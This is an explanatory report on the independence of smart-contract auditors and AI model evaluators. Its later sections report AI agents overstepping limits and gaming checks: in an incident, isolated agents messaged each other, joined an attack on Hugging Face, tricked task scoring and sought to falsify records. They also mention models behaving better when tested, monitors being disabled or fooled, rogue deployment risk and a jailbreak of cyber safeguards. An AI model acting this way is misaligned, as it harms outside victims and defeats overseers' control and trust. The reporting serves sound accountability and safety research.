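They first matched audited projects with unaudited ones that had similar technology, funding and publicity. They then used the FBI's announcement, which increased audits especially among projects governed by token-holder vote. If audits prevent hacks, these projects should have become safer than others after the announcement. Neither method showed that audits reduced the number of hacks or the amount stolen.

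However, the FBI test could easily have missed a real benefit. The announcement raised the share of these projects with an audit by about 11 percentage points. If an audit halved the risk of a hack from 4% to 2%, that increase would prevent about one hack per 440 projects, and the sample contained only about 330.

Landsman and colleagues also compared leading auditors with smaller ones. In one test, they found that projects that shared their code on GitHub hired leading auditors less often after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, perhaps because they could check more of their code themselves.

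| Comparison | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any audit or none | No correction for risk | More hacks at audited projects |
| Any audit or none | Matching similar projects | No clear difference |
| Any audit or none | FBI announcement | No clear difference |
| Leading or smaller auditor | Statistical correction for which projects buy audits | No clear difference |
| Leading or smaller auditor | Release of ChatGPT | Fewer hacks with leading auditors |
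| Leading or smaller auditor | Differences between blockchains | Fewer hacks with leading auditors |

The ChatGPT result is hard to take at face value. If the estimate is read as a change in probability, hiring a leading auditor lowers the chance of a hack by 171 percentage points, which is impossible. The test is also valid only if ChatGPT affected hacks solely by changing which auditors projects hired, but attackers could have used it to search public code for mistakes. The leading auditors are the three with the largest market shares, so these tests don't directly measure how carefully anyone worked. They offer some support for choosing a leading auditor, but users can't infer much just from knowing that a project had an audit.

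### What attackers exploited

In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues examined the audits of 43 projects that attackers later exploited. In 25 cases, the audit report did not mention the weakness. In 11, the auditors had looked for that kind of weakness and failed to find it. They reported it in the other seven, but at least three of those projects did nothing about it.

Many attackers don't need a mistake in the code. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) analyses 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, with losses of about $7.8 billion. Stolen private keys (the secret codes that control an account) and deception such as phishing accounted for about 44 per cent of the losses. A code audit doesn't normally cover how people store their keys or whether a stranger can trick them.

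Of the 218 incidents, 105 (48 per cent) involved a project with at least one public audit. That is close to the share of all projects in Landsman and colleagues' sample that had an audit. The similarity gives users no reason to treat an audit as strong protection, though it doesn't prove that audits are useless, because the two samples cover different kinds of business.

In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) identified 68 incidents in the first half of 2026 at projects with a public audit, and checked what each audit had covered. In 46 of them, the attackers got in through something no identified audit had examined, such as a signing key or a script on a website. Another 20 attacks exploited something within the scope of an audit, and that audit was typically about a year and a half old.

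Beyer and two of the ack3 study's three authors work for companies that sell audits, and auditors have an interest in attributing thefts to things they were not asked to check. Feng and colleagues, who are university researchers, also found that most of the exploited weaknesses were missing from the reports. None of these three studies can show how many attacks audits prevented, because their data include only projects that were attacked.

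### The Merlin theft

Merlin was a cryptocurrency exchange on a new network called zkSync. Its developers adapted code from another exchange and hired CertiK, one of the largest auditors, to check it. CertiK published its report on 14 April 2023. It also gave Merlin a security score of 90. According to the news site DL News, people then promoted the score as a sign that investing was safe. On 26 April, during a public sale of Merlin's new token, somebody took about $1.8 million from the exchange.

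Merlin kept its users' money in pools, each holding two cryptocurrencies. According to *Initialization Oversight*, CertiK's later analysis of the theft, Merlin's code gave one address permission to withdraw everything from each pool when the pool was created. Anyone who controlled that address could empty every pool without having to break in.

CertiK's audit had raised a related concern and advised Merlin to protect the keys to its most powerful accounts and require several people to approve their use. According to *Merlin DEX*, an anonymous article on Rekt, a site that chronicles crypto thefts, CertiK marked the issue as "Resolved" after the team promised to do this. Mikko Ohtamaa, who runs a trading company, told DL News that the report never warned that someone could take all the money in a pool. Andy Zhou, the head of a rival security firm, said CertiK should have caught the problem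 and warned users.

CertiK first argued that private key privileges are outside the scope of a smart-contract audit, according to CoinDesk's *DEX Merlin and CertiK Plan to Compensate $2M to Users Impacted* (2023). After further analysis, it concluded that the vulnerability was within the scope of its audit. Even though an auditor can't tell whether a key holder is honest, it can read the code that lets the key holder take all the funds.

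Merlin blamed its own back-end developers. CertiK also concluded that insiders had robbed Merlin's users, and said two core members of the team had refused to verify their identities. It cut Merlin's score from 90 to 38 and promised to compensate the victims. CertiK had never before promised compensation after a client cheated its investors, according to The Block's *Crypto security firm vows refunds for victims of Merlin DEX scam* (2023). By early May, CertiK had frozen $160,000 of the stolen money and committed $2 million to fighting such scams, but it said its plan for a victims' fund had run into difficulties. It did not announce any payments.

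CertiK's business survived. DL News' *CertiK plans IPO as firm works to regain trust after numerous blunders* (2026) reports that CertiK planned to sell shares to the public and that, according to its chief executive, the exchange Binance had recently become its largest investor. By then CertiK had faced criticism over other incidents, including its work for a Cambodian marketplace that criminals used. In 2026 it claimed more than 5,000 business clients and a value of over $2 billion. Investors had already valued it at $2 billion in early 2022, so these controversies may have slowed its growth.

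### Making auditors answer to users

Publishing an audit report lets users check what the auditor examined, but only if they read and understand it. Some users told Feng and colleagues that the reports were too technical or that they couldn't find the information they wanted. Merlin's users could have read the warning about powerful accounts, but a score of 90 was easier to pass on. According to CryptoSlate's *CertiK freezes $160k from stolen Merlin DEX funds*, CertiK admitted it should have made the warning clearer and promised to prioritize such risks in its summaries. A proposed standard would record on the blockchain exactly which code an auditor had examined and when, but Gattermayer and colleagues report that it is still a draft.

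Some projects invite anyone to look for flaws and pay according to their severity. In an open contest, many people examine the code during a fixed period, while a bug bounty can stay open as long as the project runs. These reviewers earn nothing by overlooking a problem, but the project still decides whether to invite them and how much to offer.

Landsman and colleagues found that projects with bounties suffered fewer hacks and smaller losses. In their simplest comparison, projects with a bounty were 0.4 percentage points less likely to be hacked. When they tried to correct for which projects offer bounties, the estimated reduction was 28 points, which is implausibly large when so few projects are hacked. That estimate also relied on the release of ChatGPT, so it shares a weakness with their test of leading auditors. Open review can also fail. In 2026 attackers exploited the exchange Ekubo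 through code that reviewers on Code4rena, a marketplace for open review, had examined less than six months earlier.

An auditor that promised to cover losses would have a direct financial reason to find every flaw, but it would also need to charge far more. Landsman and colleagues report an average loss of more than $20 million per hack, so with a 4 per cent chance of a hack, full cover would cost over $800,000 per project on average. An auditor could reduce this cost by capping payments or excluding stolen keys, but users would need to read the exclusions as carefully as the audit. CertiK's promise to Merlin's users is weak evidence for this arrangement, because CertiK made it only after the theft and then struggled to carry it out.

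Public records of failures make it easier to avoid auditors who miss vulnerabilities. Rekt keeps a leaderboard of thefts, and some projects name their auditors when they explain what went wrong. Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee* reports that Raft, a company that issued a digital currency, named its auditors after a theft in 2023.

Landsman and colleagues found that leading auditors lost 4.2 percentage points of market share, about a fifth of their average share, in the three months after a hack at a client, but no clear loss after six or twelve months. A fifth of one quarter's business is about 5 per cent of a year's, similar to what Acito and colleagues found for accounting offices after a client corrected its accounts. The estimate covers only six auditors, so it could have missed a smaller lasting loss.

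How an auditor responds to a theft may affect its business as much as what it missed. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited Poly Network before a hacker took more than $600 million from it in August 2021. CertiK published a detailed explanation within two days. Its market share fell from about 35 to 25 per cent and then recovered. Hacken mostly reassured its clients in private, and its share fell from between 15 and 20 per cent to below 5. One case can't prove that CertiK's public explanation caused the difference, but an auditor that explains a theft well may win clients even if its audit failed to prevent it.

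### Who is responsible for a misleading badge?

After the Merlin theft, Hugh Brooks, CertiK's director of security operations, said that an audit was an objective review of code and not "a stamp of approval". That is a good defense when thieves steal a key or attack a part of the system that the auditor wasn't hired to examine. In those cases the project, not the auditor, is to blame for advertising the audit as proof that everything is safe.

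That defence is weaker for Merlin. The flaw was within the audit's scope, and CertiK had accepted a promise as a solution. It had also condensed its work into a score out of 100, which people can easily take for a grade. Auditors know that projects hire them partly because their names attract users, and they profit from this too. They can't prevent every misunderstanding, but they can refuse to mark a danger as resolved until the client has removed it, and they can state the limits of their work next to the score.

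### Evaluators' names in system cards

AI developers use evaluators' names in a similar way in system cards. The evaluator may have done careful work on one subject, but readers may assume that it approved the whole model. For example, METR's and SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol could not show how well OpenAI protects the model from theft, just as a code audit can't show how well a project protects its keys. A developer can also change a model after an evaluation, as a project can change its code after an audit.

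METR's public warnings about the limits of its work help less if a developer leaves them out when it cites METR. An evaluator could ask for a contract that lets the developer use the evaluator's name only alongside a statement of which version the evaluator tested, which dangers it tested for, and what it could not examine.

An evaluator's name probably helps an AI developer less than an auditor's name helps a new, unknown exchange. People already use the large developers' products, and many will never open a system card. METR also earns no fee when a developer cites it, so it has less reason than a commercial auditor to let others use its name freely. But a developer that values the name may offer more access in return, so even an unpaid evaluator has something to gain.

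AI evaluation differs most from smart-contract auditing in how failures come to light. Merlin's users learned of the theft almost at once and knew how much was missing, and outside experts could find the faulty code because it was public. Harm from an AI model can be much harder to trace to the model, let alone to an evaluator's mistake. A public list of evaluators' failures would therefore be short and full of disputed cases, and readers would need other signs of whether an evaluator is reliable. Leading smart-contract auditors seem to lose only about a fifth of their market share, and only for a few months, after a public failure, so AI evaluators probably have even less to fear from failures that are harder to trace.

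## Who pays AI evaluators, and who gives them access?

If a public failure does little harm to an AI evaluator, its funders and the developers that give it access to their models have more influence over how it behaves. METR relies on donations, Apollo Research charges fees, and government institutes use public money. Regardless of who funds them, evaluators have mostly tested unreleased models by agreement with the developer.

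### METR: donations and free tokens

METR's *Updates* for August 2026 reported about $71 million in commitments raised over the previous six months. METR's listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED) and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK government's AI Security Institute, itself an evaluator, also funds METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

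METR has never taken money from AI companies, but its ban on donations from their employees is newer. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an earlier appeal for donations, METR founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that the organization was open to gifts from AI developers' staff as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR's *Why donate?* argues that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. A developer that dislikes a report can't cut METR's budget, and with many donors, no single one can easily do so either.

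METR does accept free tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which developers normally charge for. Barnes named free access as a conflicting incentive, and said that several developers kept providing it for research even when METR wasn't evaluating a particular model. As a rough estimate of its value, suppose METR ran 200 tasks five times each and used 100 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget in the UK institute's hacking test that OpenAI cited. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, testing one model would cost $500,000. METR could pay that if it had to, but it couldn't buy access to a model that isn't on sale.

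### Apollo Research: fees at market rates

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive the people supervising them, generally asks its clients to pay fair market value. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that evaluation should follow the example of larger, well-established industries, where people get paid. Apollo presents this as the right policy until the field has matured enough for other mechanisms to look promising.

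Apollo refuses pay that depends on what it finds. It also takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. OpenAI likewise says it never makes an assessor's pay conditional on the results.

Apollo has grown quickly under this policy. Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) still appealed for funding. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsoring organisation and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations. That November, it described a pilot in which six of its evaluators had spent four months examining the training, testing and internal use of models at OpenAI.

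A ban on pay that depends on results protects the fee for the current job, but not the chance of getting the next one. The recruitment notice *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* describes testing models from the major developers "every couple of weeks". Suppose an evaluator tests six models a year for each of four developers and charges $200,000 per test. A bad result on a developer's first model of the year wouldn't affect the fee for that test, but it could lose the evaluator that developer's other five tests, which are worth $1 million, or about a fifth of its income. The hope of repeat business is also why up-front fees didn't keep the agencies in Keser and colleagues' experiment honest.

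Apollo has also built a product to sell called Watcher, which monitors coding agents and can restrain them, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Apollo's published norms rule out grants and investments from the organisations it tests, but they don't mention sales of other products. A developer that bought both evaluations and monitoring from Apollo could withdraw more business. Income from other companies, however, would make Apollo less dependent on the few developers whose models it tests.

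### Can donors pay for a whole profession?

Supporters of fees argue that donors can't fund all the evaluation the world will need. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls donations unpredictable and insufficient for a field that has to grow. If an evaluation organization spends $500,000 a year per person, including computing and security, $71 million would pay for 142 people for one year. At $1 million per person, it would pay for 71. Donors often spread a commitment over several years, which would fund fewer people each year. METR also has to compete with developers for researchers, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its hiring.

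The field is still small enough for donors to support a good part of it, but they would struggle if every developer needed teams like Apollo's all year round. A paid evaluator can hire more people when developers order more work, while a donor-funded one has to raise the money first. However, fees pay for the work developers want to buy, so an assessment that mainly helps the public decide whether to trust a developer may have no customer.

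Evaluators can also become too dependent on a donor. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that publishes data about AI and tests models. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives amounts for roughly $50 million in donations, of which about $48 million came from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving. Losing that grant-maker would hurt Epoch's budget more than losing any developer. A grant-maker has less reason than a developer to want a favourable result, because it has no model being tested, but it may have strong views about which risks deserve study.

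Epoch takes donations and does paid work. It aims to charge clients at least as much as industry consultants do, and it spends the profits mainly on public research. Google DeepMind and xAI have hired it to evaluate models. Epoch also keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares, because it expects to need more money if AI becomes more important. These shares give it a small financial interest in the industry's success even when no developer is paying it.

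### Public money and commercial testers

A government institute doesn't need donors or customers. Its budget depends on ministers, who may want to attract AI companies as well as restrain them, but no developer can cut its funding. It still relies on developers for access. In 2024, according to *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing*, OpenAI was negotiating an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model, following a similar arrangement with the British institute. Both institutes therefore needed OpenAI's consent, though a company has more reason to grant access to a government that could regulate it than to a nonprofit that couldn't.

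The UK institute has used its access to produce unwelcome results. When it tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single method that defeated the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The method worked on every malicious request in the test, all of which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI later cited the finding as an example of how to test safeguards properly.

Irregular is a security company that tests models commercially, without relying on taxpayers or donors. It published an assessment of GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed the text. A company that tests models for a living can't decline OpenAI's offer of payment as easily as METR can. But a security company may also have customers outside AI, whose business would give it some protection if a developer stopped hiring it.

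### Does donor funding remove the pressure?

Suppose a fee-charging evaluator and a donor-funded one each spend $10 million a year and test models from the same four developers. The fee-charging evaluator earns $2 million a year from each developer. If one developer stops working with both evaluators after a severe report, the fee-charging evaluator loses income equal to a fifth of its budget, while the donor-funded one loses no income at first. But both lose access to a quarter of the unreleased models they could have studied.

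If a company refuses access, a donor-funded evaluator may lose money later, because donors like to support work that nobody else can do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, is mostly about the Frontier Risk Report. For that study, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies use them. METR told supporters that this depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. If one of the four companies had not taken part, METR would have had less to show its supporters.

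Some donors might give more if METR lost an invitation from a developer, especially if they support METR because they fear dangerous AI and the developer had plainly punished an honest report. These donors would object more to METR softening a report than to it losing the invitation.

METR's recent work suggests that an evaluator can criticize AI companies and still get access to them. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic was able to disable or fool its existing monitors with modest effort. OpenAI still let a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spend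 three weeks attacking its own monitoring system, and METR published the results in October 2026.

Four companies may accept a joint verdict more readily than one company would accept a verdict on itself alone. A developer that declined to take part would also not appear in this record. Still, METR has clearly gained access without accepting fees, and that access has grown a good deal since the informal trials of 2023.

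### What developers ask of an assessor

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the large developers, lists the qualities they look for in an assessor. An assessor should understand the danger it is testing for, use rigorous methods and judge independently. It should ask for only the information it needs, and it has to show that it can protect sensitive material before it receives any.

| What developers want | When they can check it | Does the public benefit? |
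|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Before the work, from earlier publications | Yes |
| Security | Before the work, from certificates and inspections | Yes, because a thief could misuse a stolen model |
| Confidentiality | Over years without a leak | Partly, because it also hides things the public would like to know |
| Rigorous methods | When they read the draft | Yes |
| Independent judgement | When the evaluator disagrees with them | Yes |

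Most of these qualities would also improve an evaluator's public reputation. An evaluator can therefore attract developers without being lenient, whereas in Bouvard and Levy's model only leniency attracts the sellers of bad products. But the Forum's list describes what developers say they want, so it can't show which assessor they would choose if the most rigorous one were also the most likely to embarrass them.

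Speed must also matter in practice, though it is not on the list, because a report that takes three months can't influence a release planned for next week. An evaluator that insists on more time may be more careful but look less convenient to a product team.

Researchers without this kind of relationship have much less secure access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers could suspend the accounts of people testing their models under ordinary terms of service, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process. A developer's trust therefore gives an evaluator access to unreleased models and also makes the developer less likely to mistake its tests for an attack.

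### How discretion becomes an asset

An evaluator can't prove in advance that it will keep a secret, so it has to build a record of keeping them. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, which cover unreleased models, its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. For each evaluation, researchers make a secret copy of METR's software that only the people on that project can open. Staff log slips and near-misses, and METR warns them in its rules about small giveaways, such as the title of a calendar event on the screen outside a meeting room.

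All this takes years and costs money. A new evaluator with better tests but no such record might not get access, which makes METR harder to replace and gives it some bargaining power. But METR also has a lot to lose from carelessness, because a leak could frighten all developers at once, whereas a severe report might annoy just one.

In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. It published an evaluation of an unreleased Anthropic model in September and its work on OpenAI's monitoring in October. The developers may have agreed to these projects before the disclosure, but they didn't cancel them after it.

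The same habits leave outsiders knowing less. METR warns its staff that even confirming a lack of access can reveal information by elimination, so a journalist who asked whether a developer had shut METR out might get no answer. The rules let staff comment on developers only from public information, and discourage sweeping comparisons between developers except in official communications. People who have seen inside several developers are therefore among the least free to say publicly which one is furthest ahead or most careless.

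This doesn't mean that METR goes easy on developers. It can still put a severe conclusion in an official report if its agreement allows. But a developer that values discretion can reward an evaluator for keeping quiet about a fault, much as it would for keeping a trade secret, and outsiders can't tell which of the two the evaluator is withholding.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of difficult mathematics. Epoch didn't disclose that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that its contract barred it from publicly naming OpenAI without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the launch but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI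 quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI used the benchmark in its marketing, saying that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems and the best earlier model only 2 per cent.

Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper that day. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that drew attention to the matter, noted that the first four versions had no such acknowledgement. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many hadn't known who was paying. The contract only partly explains this, because Epoch admitted that it had always been free to tell them an AI company was the sponsor.

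Epoch did not explain what OpenAI had received for its money until January 2025, after this criticism. OpenAI owned all 300 problems and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still setting aside. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. Even if OpenAI did not misuse the problems, people comparing o3 with its rivals had not known that OpenAI owned the test.

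Epoch could use the 50 reserved problems to check whether OpenAI had trained a model on the solutions it held. Such a model should do noticeably worse on the reserved problems, because OpenAI had never received their solutions. Suppose the model solved 60 per cent of the other 250 problems. If the two groups were equally hard, a score of 50 per cent on the reserved problems could easily be due to chance, but a score of 40 per cent probably would not be. The check can detect only fairly large effects, and OpenAI still received the reserved questions, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

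Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public without being asked. It still discloses on its benchmark page that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Others who use the scores can repeat this disclosure, as Our World in Data does in *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).

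The benchmark contained many errors despite the disclosure. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Nothing suggests that OpenAI, the sponsor, caused these errors. But for a year and a half it had a better chance of noticing them than its rivals did, because only OpenAI could compare most of the questions with Epoch's answers.

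Donors and developers stayed with Epoch. Coefficient Giving gave it $70,000 to improve FrontierMath in March 2025, $8.5 million for general support in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch's list of 2026 projects includes a data audit of FrontierMath for OpenAI and an evaluation of a Google DeepMind mathematics system on the same benchmark. They may have stayed because Epoch admitted its mistake and changed its rules, or because few other organisations could do the work.

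## What happens when an AI evaluator's findings displease the developer?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept hiring Epoch AI after a mistake that embarrassed Epoch more than it embarrassed them. But when an evaluator criticises a developer, the developer may be able to edit or block the criticism, and it can decline to invite the evaluator again. METR published enough about its contracts in 2026 for outsiders to see what several developers did.

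### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how the project worked:

1. Each company gave METR access to its models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information.
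2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until it had approved any, it could leave the project silently, for any reason.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it, but they had no right to approve it.

METR calls the last step a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts that required a company's approval. But the right to leave partly replaced the old veto. Each company could read METR's private view of it while it could still leave easily and invisibly, and METR knew this when it wrote. A company that left would have withdrawn only its own information, though, whereas a veto would have stopped the whole report.

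The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this influenced the project. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

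METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions. Its defence is reasonable as far as it goes, since a careful author would cut a weak and irrelevant claim about anybody. The rule would mislead readers only if METR applied it more strictly to criticism than to praise. For example, if METR had ten minor claims that flattered the companies and ten that didn't, and cut six of the unflattering ones, readers would see ten favourable claims and four unfavourable. Every sentence could be accurate and the main conclusion right, but the companies would still look better than they should.

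Outsiders don't know how many claims METR cut, which companies those claims concerned, or whether a fifth company joined and then left. Because METR avoided comparisons, they also can't tell which of the four had the weakest safeguards. The lack of comparisons doesn't help careful developers either. In Bouvard and Levy's model, sellers of good products want a strict certifier because its approval distinguishes them from other sellers, which a joint report of this kind doesn't do.

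METR told both its clients and the public about these allowances. In Frenkel's model, a certifier gains from favours only while clients know about them and the public doesn't, so one that wanted a double reputation would have kept the allowances from the public. The companies still know more than the public does, because each can compare its private report with the public one.

### A critical review of Anthropic

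METR had by then reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the company that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but called several of the supporting claims weak. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed and the risk that the model behaved better when it suspected it was being tested.

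METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May 2026, was harsher. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The most important question, according to METR, was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 per cent.

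Five employees at first chose some other answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thought this could push answers towards lower risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure. The survey also told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. METR also objected that AI could speed up AI research enormously while people still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation didn't rule out the danger.

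Anthropic could have vetoed this review, in which METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It had time to do so after receiving a list of METR's disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, but it let METR publish and redacted nothing. It had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so a veto would have been much easier to notice than a silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report.

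METR (2026) recommended that people read the original review rather than the updated one, which leaves out two criticisms that Anthropic was expected to address. Keeping both versions available lets a developer get credit for fixing a fault while the original criticism stays on record.

### OpenAI's invitation after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents worked together to trick the software scoring their tasks and looked for ways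 to falsify the records of their actions.

OpenAI had planned for the investigators to stay two days. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they said the data was incomplete. In response, OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set.

The investigation was still narrow. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded earlier incidents during training, in which agents had used similar message boards since May.

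METR had wanted more than this. On 28 July, the day before the investigators arrived, it published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR proposed letting investigators search training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred, and that it said experiments leaving out parts of that data would help find the cause. The agreement with OpenAI let the investigators describe what the agents did, but gave them little chance to find out why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

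OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. It took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

METR again admits that relationships affected its judgement. It worried that a report that was too uncomfortable for OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents, and it says this influenced how it drafted and edited the report and handled redactions. It stands by its conclusions here. Unlike a threat from the client, this pressure would exist even if OpenAI welcomed the whole report, because an evaluator that wants more investigations in future has a reason to make the current one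 tolerable to other developers.

The attack had a victim outside OpenAI, so the company had good reason to want an outside account. People were unlikely to be satisfied with its own explanation, and a report by an evaluator known for leniency wouldn't have helped much. A developer in that position may prefer a strict evaluator because people are more likely to believe it, but the developer can still limit the questions the evaluator investigates. OpenAI published its own report, which drew on the investigation, but METR didn't see that report beforehand or check its claims. Readers who saw METR's name in connection with the incident could easily have thought METR had reviewed the report.

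### Anthropic gives METR more access

Anthropic kept working with METR after the critical review in May. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten working days to test the model, according to METR (2026). A METR report published later in September describes another ten days of testing for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

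A much deeper project had already begun. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access".

Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. It had other reasons to want an outsider's endorsement. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes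 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both slowed part of their training after a wave of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved.

These pressures overlapped, so it is hard to say which mattered. Anthropic signed the Accord in late September, too late to explain why the project began in August. The agent incidents and the share sale are more plausible explanations. But Anthropic asked METR to study the general pace of its research, unlike OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, so its invitation is weaker evidence that incidents lead developers to seek out strict evaluators.

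METR published the results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI itself. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

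METR also revealed a difference between what Anthropic had written publicly and privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Privately, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

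An outsider would have needed access to make that comparison. METR published it while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares and had strong reasons to want good publicity. The contract evidently left METR free to make at least this criticism.

### Did the contracts change?

METR wrote in May that it wanted developers to give up their general veto and keep only the right to remove sensitive information. Later contracts gradually moved in that direction.

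| METR publication in 2026 | The developer's power over the text | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May, review of Anthropic's argument about automated research | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| 19 May, *Frontier Risk Report* | Redaction of a company's own information, and the right to leave | Some details removed, not all with a note |
| 26 June, GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Approval | No change to METR's conclusions |
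| 26 August, Hugging Face investigation | Redaction of non-public information | Fewer direct quotations, some figures removed |
| 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 summary | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October, review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| 5 November, assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

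The October veto came from an earlier agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had engaged them before it announced deeper access for evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future. They made small changes after Anthropic's comments but didn't alter any conclusions.

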